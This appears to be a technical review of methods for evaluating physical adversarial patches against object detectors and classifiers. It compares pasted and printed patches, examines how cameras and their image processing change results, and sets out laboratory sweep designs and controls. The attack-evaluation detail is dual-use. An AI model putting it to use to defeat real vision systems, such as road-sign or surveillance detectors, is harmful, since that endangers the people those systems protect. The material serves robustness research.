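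Angle and size affected the pasted and printed patches in much the same way. Both kept working when tilted by up to about 40 degrees, sideways or up and down. Both stopped working when turned by more than about 20 degrees in the plane of the image, like a crooked picture on a wall. Larger patches did better in both settings. However, the pasted patch had a higher success rate throughout.

To test the effect of brightness, the researchers fixed the camera's exposure and varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. When the image became overexposed, the printed patch stopped working, and mAP rose to its level with no patch in the scene. The pasted patch worked equally well across the whole range of digital brightness. A test that randomly changes the brightness of pasted patches could therefore miss this failure.

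The largest difference came from shining a coloured lamp on the scene. mAP was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the best-matched digital version, so the pasted patch suppressed many more detections. Schack and colleagues call this a discrepancy of about 64%, which is the difference as a share of the physical score; the absolute difference is 26 points. The printed patch failed at lamp hues between 200 and 300 degrees (mostly blues and purples), while the pasted patch weakened only slightly, at hues between 150 and 200 degrees.

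"Best-matched" here means matched only by adjusting brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The researchers trained a small neural network to choose these four settings so that a photograph taken in natural light would look like one taken under the lamp. They had only 28 images, 23 of which they used for training, and the match was poor. Each setting applies to the whole image, whereas a real lamp changes the look of each material differently. A better simulation of the light might give a result closer to 0.40.

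The digital image also contained the original pattern, while the photograph contained the print, so the 26-point difference includes any loss from printing as well as the effect of the light. In a separate test, the detector's performance was steady under real coloured light but fluctuated when software changed the hue, so the digital recolouring may have caused some of the missed detections. Comparing how much the patch lowered mAP in each version would show whether it did, but this requires the mAP of both versions without a patch.

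Some of their other results suggest that the patch lost performance in the real room more because of how light fell on the paper than because of the duller ink. When they pasted a digital imitation of the printed patch into the scene, it performed much like the original pattern in the same position. As they reduced the number of colours in the image, the two versions continued to perform almost identically. However, a simple imitation may not capture everything that printing changes.

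The overexposure result doesn't generalize to the local patch, which worked better in brighter light for most objects. The detector's confidence in the picture of the person fell from 0.63 at 4 lux to 0.01 at 61 lux, but its confidence in the tennis racket rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.75 at 50 lux. Results for individual objects also differ from the paper's summary that the local patch worked relatively well up to 30 degrees of rotation. Tilting the patch by 30 degrees in one direction raised confidence in the racket from 0.13 to 0.77.

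Schack and colleagues also checked that the local patch wasn't just covering the object when they varied its size. They put a patch of random noise in the same place and counted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial pattern. This rule excluded the largest patch on the plant and the bottle.

### The end-to-end study of 2025

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that patches lost much more of their effectiveness when printed. They made patches for five objects and two detectors, pasted the patches into images, and then printed the patches on an industrial printer costing about $35,000. The camera was half a metre from the objects. The detectors' mean confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a pasted patch and 0.90 with a printed one. Printing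 reduced the average fall in confidence from 0.31 to 0.07.

The average hides large differences between objects. These are the confidence scores from YOLOv3.

| Object | No patch | Pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The cup patch kept about half its effect in print, while the bottle patch lost nearly all of it. The detector was more confident about the plant with the printed patch than with no patch. At a confidence threshold of 0.50, the pasted patches would have hidden only the cup and the plant from this detector, and none of the five objects from the other detector, Faster R-CNN. Across both detectors, the pasted patches would therefore have hidden the object in two of ten cases and the printed patches in none, a much less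 striking difference than the one in confidence scores.

Biton and colleagues conclude that digitally made patches are not effective in the physical world for the detectors, methods and objects they tested. Their data support this, but the conclusion doesn't extend to printed patches in general. They used a software library's default settings, and one of the two methods, DPatch, had originally been tested only on digital images. They also use the results to motivate their own method, which optimises a patch while a projector shines it on the object.

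The researchers examined two possible causes of the loss, printing and noise. To measure the effect of printing, they compared three pasted patches with printed copies, using three cameras, and found that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. To measure noise, they photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds, and 78.26% of pixels differed from one photograph to the next.

Neither percentage is a good measure of the size of the error, because a pixel counts as different even if it changes by a single level out of 255. Doing nothing for 30 seconds changes 78% of pixels, so 99% for printing isn't very surprising. The largest change in any one pixel, which averaged 221 levels for printing and 75 for noise, is a little more informative. But a slight misalignment at the edge between a black cell and a white one can produce a change that large even if the colours are perfect. The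 median colour error on a printed chart is a better measure of the printer's effect.

In a later and perhaps more useful comparison from the same paper, pasted patches changed the most affected pixel by an average of 233 levels relative to photographs of the bare object, while printed patches changed it by only 49. The prints apparently had far less contrast with the objects beneath them. Their 49-level change was also smaller than the 75-level change the camera produced between two shots of the same scene. The images came from different experiments, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that faint prints explain much of the loss.

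### When printing does little harm

Du and colleagues tested their patch designs, both pasted and printed, on real cars seen from a tenth-floor balcony above a side street and from a drone above a car park. The table shows how much the patches reduced objectness.

| Patch and location | Pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Roof patch, side street | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Strips around the car, side street | 81% | 25% and 57% |
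| Roof patch, car park | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the side street, the printed roof patch did better than the average result from digital pasting in five of six combinations of car, lighting and movement. In the car park, it did worse on all three cars. The strips worked better than the roof patch when pasted digitally, but worse when printed.

Woo and Lee's other explanation, besides the roof patch's steadier visibility, is that strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so small errors in placement, viewpoint or scale can weaken them. However, Woo and Lee's paper does not confirm the reversal independently, because its table of physical results repeats figures from Du and colleagues' paper, which it cites as the source. The digital scores are new, so the comparison probably uses different patches in the digital and physical tests.

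The side-street result shows that a printed patch can have roughly as large an effect as a pasted one. It does not prove that printing strengthened the roof patch, because the objectness formulas for pasted and printed patches differ. Du and colleagues also reported no printed control patch. A random pattern reduced objectness by 29% when pasted, so some of the printed patch's effect probably came from covering the roof.

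*Busting the Paper Ballot* provides a clearer case and the best evidence of how much the gap can vary. The researchers altered 500 images of empty ballot bubbles so that models would read them as marked, changing no pixel by more than 16 levels out of 255. They tested the files, then printed and scanned them. Because the prints were scanned, viewpoint, distance and mounting don't affect the comparison. The attack gains below come from the published accuracies.

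| Model | Gain on image files | Gain after printing and scanning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 87 points | 85 points | 3 points |
| CaiT | 100 points | 86 points | 14 points |
| Twins | 100 points | 16 points | 84 points |
| ResNet-20 | 100 points | 3 points | 97 points |
| SimpleCNN | 100 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| VGG-16 | 100 points | 0 points | 100 points |

The attack was equally strong on nearly every model before printing, so the digital results did not indicate which models it would still fool afterwards. The printed images also passed through the noise-removing network before reaching the models, which may have removed some of the adversarial pattern along with the printing noise. The gap between digital and physical results therefore reflects the combined effect of printing, scanning and noise removal.

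With changes of at most 8 levels, the gap reversed slightly for CaiT, which shows that an attack can work better in print than digitally. The attack fooled CaiT on 13 of the 500 scans but on none of the 500 digital files, although CaiT read every unaltered scan correctly. Printing darkens the bubbles, which perhaps helped push a few altered ones towards "marked".

Biton and colleagues tested projected patches against several detectors. Patches that they optimised through the projector and camera cut confidence by 52.4% on average, compared with 39.1% for pasted patches from the same attack method. This suggests that optimising in the real setting can help, but it doesn't measure how one pattern's effect changes between digital and physical tests, because the patterns were different and the projector also lit up the surrounding scene.

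A single conversion factor from digital to physical success would be misleading. The gap depends on the pattern, as Kurakin and colleagues' printed photographs showed in 2016, and on the model, the object and the light. It also depends on the digital score, because a patch that succeeds on every edited image cannot do better in print, and one that almost never succeeds cannot do much worse. Choosing patches by their digital scores adds a bias. If a researcher makes 50 patches and prints the one that scored highest, some of that score was probably luck, so the printed patch will tend to score lower even if printing does no damage. Rescoring the chosen patch on new edited images before printing it removes this bias.

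### Finding the step that causes the loss

When a printed patch does worse than its pasted version, the tester can measure how much of the loss comes from each step. The tester first lays the unmounted print flat and photographs it close up in even light, then straightens this photograph and pastes it into the photographs of the bare object in place of the original pattern. Any fall in success comes from printing and photographing the patch, because the print hasn't been mounted on the object yet.

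Correcting the colours in that close-up then separates the effects of colour errors from those of changes in detail. A printed chart of known colours, photographed in the same light, shows how each colour changed. *TRAP* uses a similar board to train a small network that predicts how digital colours will look once printed and captured. Correcting the close-up requires the reverse mapping, from captured colours back to the intended ones. If the corrected patch recovers most of its success when pasted, colour was the main problem. If it doesn't, the likely causes are printer dots, blur or lost detail. Correction can't recover the difference between two colours that the printer turned into the same one.

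The tester then goes back to the uncorrected close-up and restores the real conditions one at a time. To reproduce the perspective, the tester aligns the pasted patch's corners with those of the mounted print. For light and shadow, the tester photographs a plain matt card in the patch's position and applies its variations in brightness and colour to the pasted patch. To work out how much blur to add, the tester photographs a printed black-and-white edge at the same distance. The last test uses the mounted print itself.

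| Version | Miss rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, pasted flat | 82% | |
| Close-up of the print, pasted flat | 58% | −24 points |
| With perspective added | 55% | −3 points |
| With light and shadow added | 41% | −14 points |
| With blur and loss of detail added | 36% | −5 points |
| Real print, mounted and photographed | 30% | −6 points |

If the colour-corrected close-up had a miss rate of 76%, colour would account for 18 of the 24 points lost at the printing step. The other 6 points would come from effects missing from the simulation, such as gloss, creases or the camera adjusting its exposure to the patch. With only a few dozen photographs per version, a difference of 3 or 5 points could easily be noise.

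Two physical tests can check the digital diagnosis. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) displays patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, in a laboratory with controlled lighting, so that every patch has the same position, angle and size. If a pattern works on the screen but not as a print in the same place, printing is a likely cause. But a screen gives off its own light, so it can't reproduce shadows or the look of paper. Zhu and colleagues first printed whole images that contained their patches and photographed the prints, then placed printed patches in real scenes. If a patch worked in the first stage but failed in the second, the cause would more likely be mounting, lighting or viewpoint than the printer.

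The loss assigned to each factor depends on the order in which the tester adds them. Blur may do little damage to a patch in full colour but stop one already weakened by poor printing from working. Once a patch has stopped working, factors added later can't show any further loss. The tester can check for these effects by adding the factors again in reverse order. If the losses change a lot, the factors are acting together, and it makes more sense to report their combined effect than to attribute the loss to one of them.

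## Controlling for the camera and its image processing

The same printed attack can fool a model when photographed with one camera and fail with another, even in the same scene. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a printed patch hid the person carrying it from the detector in 35% of photographs from a Canon camera and in none from an iPhone. A tester who changes cameras between two tests may therefore mistake a difference between cameras for a difference between patches.

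Security researchers have paid little attention to the stage that contains the camera's image signal processor (ISP). *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), placed only five of the 42 security papers it reviewed at that stage.

### What each stage does to a pattern

A lens blurs fine detail, and blurs it more when the patch lies outside the depth of field, the range of distances that look sharp. If the camera focuses on the background, the blur can weaken a pattern of small cells while leaving one made of large blocks almost intact.

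Exposure depends on the aperture, the shutter time and the ISO setting, which adjusts the sensor's sensitivity. With too much light, white and pale yellow cells both reach the maximum pixel value and look identical. This probably explains why the printed patch that Schack and colleagues tested failed in overexposed images. Two equally bright photographs may also preserve a pattern differently, because cameras can reach the same brightness with different settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) explains that a slow shutter adds motion blur, a high ISO can add noise and a wide aperture reduces the depth of field.

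Noise also varies between cameras. When Biton and colleagues photographed their unchanging scene, the largest change in any pixel between consecutive shots was 33 to 78 levels with an iPhone 16, 45 to 87 with a stereo camera and 88 to 125 with a dashcam.

A sensor measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters. In the common Bayer mosaic, each block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, which can create false colours where a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Some car cameras use a mosaic with one red filter and three clear ones. These cameras can't distinguish blue from green of the same brightness, so a pattern that relies on that contrast should be less effective. None of the attacks and defences that Kühr and colleagues reviewed considered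 the colour filters.

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors so that neutral surfaces look neutral, as *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes. A large red patch can cause automatic white balance to reduce red across the whole photograph.

The tone curve converts measured light into pixel values and usually brightens the shadows. A typical curve is 255 × L^(1/2.2), where L is the light as a share of the maximum. With this curve, cells at 2% and 4% are 16 levels apart, while cells at 80% and 82% are only 3 apart. A camera with a different curve changes the contrast inside the patch, even if the photographs look equally bright overall.

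Denoising smooths out small random variations and may also smooth out fine parts of a pattern. Sharpening amplifies fine detail to compensate for lens blur and soft demosaicing. *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that sharpening can overshoot and leave halos along edges. The borders between a patch's cells are edges, so sharpening may strengthen them.

Compression discards detail to save space. It undid many of the subtle alterations in the 2016 experiments, but it doesn't always weaken a patch. When Wei and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence on photographs of three printed patches, the success rates of two patches rose by about 21 percentage points and that of the third fell by 2.5 points. They conclude only that the defence was ineffective. They don't report how often the detector missed people without patches after compression, so part of the rise may have come from compression making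 people harder to detect, with or without a patch. The same compression barely changed average precision on edited images, so a digital test would not have revealed the effect.

The last step is resizing. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 640 averages about 39 pixels into each new one, which hides much of the noise and sharpening. Reducing it from 1,280 pixels wide averages only four, so it hides less. Software that skips pixels instead of averaging them keeps more of the noise.

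### Locked and automatic settings

With automatic camera settings, swapping one patch for another can change the whole photograph. A dark patch that fills much of the frame makes the camera brighten everything, including the person's face and the background. A pale control patch has the opposite effect, so the two photographs differ in more than the pattern. Locking focus, exposure and white balance prevents this.

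A test with locked camera settings can show that the pattern causes errors at those settings, but not what happens in a product whose camera adjusts itself. Running the test with automatic settings on the product's own camera shows how well the attack works in the tested scenes. That result includes any help or harm from the camera's adjustments, so it can't be attributed to the pattern alone.

The choice of camera settings also affects how well a model performs without any attack. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 pictures in six kinds of light, using automatic exposure and 27 fixed combinations of ISO, shutter time and aperture. Averaged over 12 classifiers, accuracy was 34% with automatic exposure and 58% with the best single fixed combination. Choosing the best combination for each picture and model after seeing the results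 raised it to 77%. A laboratory that locks its camera at a favourable setting may therefore start from a much lower error rate than a product would, and needs to measure the control at every setting it uses.

Automatic exposure may also perform differently on screens and paper. The pictures in that dataset were prints, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), while an earlier dataset used a monitor. Automatic exposure scored 34% on the prints, against 21% for the average fixed combination, but 60% on the monitor, against 66%. The lighting also differed, so the screen may not be the only cause, but a tester who displays patches on a monitor shouldn't assume that the camera will respond to paper in the same way.

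A tester can use one more set of photographs to separate the effect of the camera's automatic adjustment from that of the patch's pattern. Suppose that with automatic settings a detector misses 50% of people with an adversarial patch and 10% with a control patch. The tester then locks the camera to the settings it chose for the adversarial patch and photographs the control again. If the control's miss rate rises to 25%, the camera's adjustment accounts for 15 points of the 40-point difference, and the pattern accounts for the other 25.

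Locking every step of a camera's image processing is hard. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) points out that hardware ISPs are proprietary and that users don't know how their modules behave. A phone with fixed exposure may still vary its denoising or tone curve from scene to scene. Saving the raw sensor data lets the tester process one exposure in several ways. Kühr and colleagues built a testbed for this from a Raspberry Pi and a camera module for about $70. It saves each exposure before and after ISP processing.

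They also used it to show how much one setting can matter. They placed a laser rangefinder below a stop sign 10 metres away and aimed it at the camera. The detector missed the sign when the camera's high-dynamic-range mode was off, and found it with a confidence of 0.99 when the mode was on. This was a single demonstration with a laser rather than a patch, but readers could not have interpreted the result if the report had left out the mode.

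### Six cameras and one detector

Wei and colleagues photographed a person carrying a patch alongside another person without one, using two cameras (a Sony α7R4 and a Canon DS126231) and four phones (an iPhone 15, a Redmi K20, a Huawei P50 and a Samsung S22). In each of four sessions they took five photographs of each patch with each device, so every success rate below comes from 20 images. The victim model was YOLOv5, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. An attack counted as a failure if the model detected the carrier at all, even with a box around only half the body.

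| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New method, no simulated ISP | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| New method, random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| New method in full | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

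The random-noise patch never hid anyone, so covering part of the body doesn't explain the other results. Differences of 5 or 10 percentage points mean little because they represent only one or two photographs. One picture also isn't enough to judge a camera. The paper's opening illustration shows AdvPatch succeeding only with the Samsung, but over all 20 photographs it did best with the Canon.

Wei and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a camera's image signal processor (ISP), using 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source ISP simulator. The network has six adjustable settings, which cover the tone curve, colour correction, brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, and two kinds of filtering. During optimisation, the software alternates between strengthening the patch and searching for ISP settings that weaken it. This search gave an average success rate of 96%, compared with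 68% using random settings and 70% without a simulated ISP.

The simulation processes only the patch, before software pastes it into the scene, so it leaves out adjustments that depend on the whole image. It also omits exposure time, aperture and ISO, a limitation stated in the paper. The six devices differ in their lenses and sensors as well as their ISPs, so the physical results show that the choice of camera matters, but not which part of the camera is responsible.

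Wei and colleagues' digital results don't support their general claim that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks. AdvPatch succeeded 20% of the time without a simulated ISP and 23% to 38% of the time under four ISP settings. The rate for random noise rose too, from 7% to as much as 15%, so the processing itself probably caused some of the extra misses.

### Patterns made for one processor

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tried to make patterns that fool a classifier when its images come from one image signal processor (ISP) but not when they come from another. They tested two hardware ISPs, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, and two simple software ones. They displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them and added a faint pattern to the raw files. Each ISP then converted the altered files into ordinary images for the classifier.

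They compared patterns optimised only to succeed on one ISP with patterns also optimised to leave the other ISPs' results unchanged. They call the first kind "untargeted" camera attacks and the second "targeted", but both aim for a chosen wrong class. The table shows the results for the two hardware ISPs.

| Pattern made for | Type of pattern | Chosen wrong class on that ISP | Any wrong class on the other hardware ISP |
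|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 28.4% |
| Myriad 2 | Specific to one ISP | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| Mali C71 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 34.3% |
| Mali C71 | Specific to one ISP | 93.8% | 4.8% |

Even the ordinary patterns lost most of their effect on the other ISP. The true loss is larger than the table shows because the last column includes any error, while the column before it includes only the chosen one. In one example, the Mali C71 suppressed the pattern in a dark area of the image, but the other ISPs did not.

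The pattern never passed through a lens, although the paper calls this a physical ISP attack. In a separate experiment that came closer to a physical attack, Phan and colleagues displayed the altered pictures on the monitor and photographed them through two different lenses, using the Mali C71 to process the images from both. Patterns made for one lens succeeded about 90% of the time through that lens and less than 10% of the time through the other. These faint patterns were designed to be camera-specific, so a bold printed patch's success rate would probably vary less between cameras. Still, the results show that two products with the same classifier are not necessarily equally vulnerable.

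### Comparing two patches on three cameras

A crossed design tests every patch with every camera. For example, a tester could photograph patch A, patch B and a control patch with each of three cameras and record how often the detector misses the person.

| Camera | Control | Patch A | Patch B | Advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashcam | 10% | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| Phone | 5% | 60% | 55% | +5 points |
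| Security camera | 15% | 30% | 75% | −45 points |
| Average | 10% | 53% | 60% | −7 points |

A tester with only the dashcam would report that patch A is clearly stronger than patch B, and one with only the security camera would report the opposite. The miss rate for a patch on a camera is m + p + c + i, where m is the overall average, p is the patch's average effect, c is the camera's average effect, and i is the extra effect of that pairing. Comparing A and B on one camera cancels m and c but leaves (p_A − p_B) + (i_A − i_B). For the dashcam, this is −7 + 27, or +20 points, even though A's average miss rate across cameras is 7 points lower than B's. Taking more photographs with the dashcam would make the 20-point estimate more precise but would not remove the 27 points that come from the pairing.

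The three differences average −7 points, but they vary so much that this mean has a standard error of about 20 points. The test therefore doesn't show which patch is stronger on cameras in general, and finding out would require testing more cameras. If a product's camera is known, the tester can use the result for that camera.

The physical results from Wei and colleagues show a similar reversal. Their patch made without a simulated ISP did 25 points better than the one made with random ISP settings through the Samsung, but 20 points worse through the Sony, although their averages were almost equal. Chance may explain some of this 45-point swing, because it has a standard error of about 21 points with 20 photographs per result, and these are the two most extreme of the six cameras.

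Biton and colleagues measured the pixel error between three printed patches, as recorded by different cameras, and their digital originals. The patch with the smallest error through the stereo camera and the dashcam had the largest error through the iPhone. These errors are not success rates, but they suggest that even a ranking of print quality depends on the camera.

Many tests still use a single camera. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences on 540 frames from an iPhone 16 Pro. A defence called PAD did well on edited images but did worse than many others on the iPhone frames, where it often mistook people for patches. Repeating the comparison with a second camera would show whether that weakness is specific to the phone.

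Distance also matters in a crossed test, because at the same distance a patch appears smaller in the image from a wide-angle dashcam than in one from a phone with a narrower view. Testers can keep the distance equal, which compares the cameras as people would use them. Or they can move each camera until the patch has the same width in the model's input, which removes the difference in size but slightly changes the perspective.

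### What to record

Another laboratory needs the following details to repeat the capture.

| Part of the capture | Details |
|---|---|
| Camera and lens | Model, firmware or app version, focal length, aperture, focus distance, colour-filter mosaic, any added filter |
| Exposure | Shutter time, ISO or gain, exposure compensation, high-dynamic-range mode |
| Colour | White-balance factors, colour matrix, black and white levels |
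| Processing | Tone curve, denoising, sharpening, lens correction, stabilisation |
| File | Raw or processed, bit depth, JPEG quality or video codec and bit rate |
| Model input | Crop, final size, resizing method, software version |
| Control | Which settings were locked, and the values the camera used for the others in each photograph |

Cameras write many of these values into the image file as metadata. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), for example, reads the white balance, the black and white levels and the colour matrix from this metadata. Editing software may remove it, so testers should publish the original files. If the manufacturer keeps the processing secret, the tester can also publish a raw file for each condition and a photograph of a colour chart and a sharp black-and-white edge taken in the same light. Another laboratory can photograph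 the same chart and edge to see how its own camera differs.

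## Sweeping viewpoint, distance and lighting in the laboratory

A tester can map part of the range of conditions in which an attack works by locking the camera's settings, keeping the patch the same, and varying the camera's position and the lighting. The result depends heavily on which conditions the tester includes and which controls they photograph alongside the patch.

### The road-sign test of 2017

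In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) proposed a test for physical attacks with a stationary stage and a drive-by stage, because they knew of no standard test. In the stationary stage, they photographed clean and altered road signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away, keeping the camera at roughly the same height. They used five angles from 0 to 60 degrees at 5 feet, three angles up to 30 degrees at 10 feet, and only 0 and 15 degrees at 15 and 20 feet. At 25, 30 and 40 feet, they photographed the signs only from straight ahead.

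The attacks targeted two classifiers, LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German ones. The published results list one classification per position, so each position accounts for 6.7 percentage points of the success rate.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign printed as a poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
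| Right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

LISA-CNN classified every clean sign correctly, so its ordinary mistakes don't explain these results. The test didn't include a sign with plain stickers, so it can't show how much of the effect came from just covering part of the sign. But plain stickers probably wouldn't make a classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, as the abstract stickers did.

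One picture per position leaves some results hard to interpret. From 10 feet, GTSRB-CNN classified the abstract-sticker sign correctly at 15 degrees but as a speed limit sign at 0 and 30 degrees. The correct result at 15 degrees could be a real weak spot in the attack or an accident of one photograph. *GRAPHITE* (2020), a later study of attacks on road signs, used 14 of the same 15 positions but took five pictures at each.

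Eykholt and colleagues didn't control the light, which ranged from indoor to outdoor. They also cropped every image by hand to put the sign where the classifier required it. When they cropped the abstract-sticker images semi-randomly instead, the rate at which the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong class fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Cropping therefore affected the results about as much as anything they varied deliberately, so a sweep should use the same automatic cropping as the product being tested.

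### Choosing ranges and combinations

The ranges should come from the intended use. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and described them as typical near, medium and far views for surveillance. However, a camera mounted 3 metres up is at least 1.7 metres from a patch worn at a height of 1.3 metres, so none of the tested distances could occur with that camera.

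The same camera looks down at about 40 degrees when the wearer is 2 metres away along the floor, and at about 10 degrees at 10 metres. Distance and vertical angle change together, so a grid that varies them separately includes views that never occur when the product is in use. Similarly, the positions that Eykholt and colleagues chose cover a narrower range of angles at longer distances. If they measured distance from the camera to the sign, every position lay within about 1.6 metres of a line straight out from the sign. A camera 40 feet away at 60 degrees would have been more than 10 metres to the side.

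A designer's EOT ranges can be far too narrow for a sweep. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, allowed size changes of only 10%, but a sign looks eight times as wide from 5 feet as from 40 feet.

A tester then has to decide how to combine the factors, and varying one at a time takes the fewest tests. *MVPatch* (2023) compared patches against person detectors at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, always from straight ahead, and included an ordinary picture as a control. Two of the adversarial patches were strong at 1 metre, while two others did better at 2 metres, so a test at a single distance could have favoured either pair.

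Varying one factor at a time misses failures that occur only when two factors change together. Suppose a patch works only if it is at least 40 pixels wide in the image. It is 100 pixels wide when the camera faces it directly from 3 metres away. Moving the camera out to 6 metres reduces the width to 50 pixels, and so does turning the patch by 60 degrees at 3 metres. The patch passes both tests, but with both changes at once it is only 25 pixels wide and fails.

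Testing every combination of factors would reveal interactions between them, but it requires many more tests than varying one factor at a time from a single baseline. With eight distances, seven horizontal angles, five vertical angles and four light levels, the full grid has 1,120 conditions, compared with 21 for the simpler sweep. A reasonable compromise is to test every combination of distance and horizontal angle, because both change the size of the patch in the image, and to repeat that grid at two or three light levels.

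Sparse sweeps can also make it hard to separate the effects of distance, angle and lighting. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested 30 patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and at five light levels, using 540 frames. That is 18 frames per patch, too few to cover all 15 combinations of distance and light level at more than one angle. The detector's average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% with distance, but part of that rise could come from differences in the angles and light levels sampled at each distance.

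### The order of conditions

Light drifts, lamps warm up and prints curl, so a tester who photographs patch A in the morning and patch B in the afternoon can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the patches or the time of day. *Randomized block designs*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the general rule: "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." A block is a set of measurements taken while the unwanted influences stay constant.

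In a sweep, each combination of camera position and lamp setting is a natural block. The tester photographs every patch and every control in random order before changing the position or the lamps. Comparing patches within a block cancels the effects of that position that all of them share.

Swapping a patch takes seconds, but moving and realigning a camera takes much longer, so testers tend to finish everything at 2 metres before going to 3. Statisticians call this a split-plot design. NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* gives an example with 16 copper strips plated in sets of four. The solution's strength changes only between sets, so the comparison between strengths is based on four sets, not 16 strips.

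If the camera is set up only once at 3 metres in a distance sweep and is slightly crooked, all the photographs taken there share the error, however many there are. The remedy is to return to each distance at least once more, in a new random order, and set up the camera again. The analysis then needs separate error estimates for comparing distances and for comparing patches. NIST warns that using a single estimate for both can produce invalid conclusions.

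### Measuring the light

Some papers describe light in terms that another laboratory can't reproduce. The 30-patch sweep described above numbered its light levels from 1 to 5 and found that attacks weakened as the light increased. The printed patch that Schack and colleagues tested also failed in bright light, once the image became overexposed. Without meter readings for the five levels, nobody can tell whether the two results cover the same range of brightness.

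Lighting should be measured in lux, the light reaching each square metre of a surface, because lumens give only a lamp's total output. Spread evenly over one square metre, 450 lumens produce 450 lux, but over four square metres they produce about 113. The tester should hold the light meter flat against the patch, facing outwards, and take readings before and after each block.

The colour of the light and the direction of the camera also matter. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) reports brightness levels of 800 and 1,200 lux and colour temperatures of 3,000 kelvin (a warm white) and 5,000 kelvin (a more neutral white). Its camera moved along an arc of about 45 degrees around each print to capture reflections from the surface.

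Some tests need more than one light reading. *SLAP* (2020) projected patterns onto a stop sign and found that the attack succeeded consistently with 800 lux from the projector and 120 lux in the surroundings. The attack quickly failed as the surrounding light increased. A printed patch that hangs in shade against a sunlit background also needs two readings, one for the patch and one for the background, because the camera's exposure may suit only one of them.

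### What a blank square of paper can do

Each control rules out a different explanation for the model's errors. The bare object shows how often the model fails without any attack. A blank patch of the same size shows the effect of covering the object. A random patch shows whether any busy pattern would work as well. It's most informative when it has the same colours and average brightness as the adversarial patch, which can be done by shuffling that patch's cells.

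A test of an attack that aims for a chosen class also needs an ordinary picture of that class as a control. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) compared its patches, which made classifiers report a toaster, with a photograph of a toaster. The photograph was less effective, so the patches' effect did not come only from their resemblance to a toaster.

In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) tested adversarial patches under 20 combinations of distance, placement and lighting. They placed a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas, stuck patches 2 inches square onto the sheet, and fixed a camera 5 inches in front of it. The vase stood 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches behind the sheet. The patch was either centred on the vase or slightly to the right, and the lamp was either a 390-lumen halogen bulb or a 450-lumen LED.

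They locked the camera's focus, exposure time and white balance, and gave each bulb 30 seconds to warm up. In each condition they captured 500 frames per patch and ran the YOLOv2 detector on every frame. Of the three adversarial patches, one lowered only objectness. The other two lowered the product of objectness and the class score for "vase", and differed in the pictures used to make them. The blank control was a white square of office paper.

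Their score for a patch P over a set of conditions E is

S(P, E) = (1 ÷ |E|) × Σ (f₀,ₑ − f_P,ₑ) ÷ n.

Here |E| is the number of conditions, f₀,ₑ is the number of detections in condition e without a patch, f_P,ₑ is the number with one, and n is the number of frames. The score is the attack gain averaged over conditions. It equals 1 if the detector always finds the bare vase and never finds the patched one, and it is negative if the patch helps the detector.

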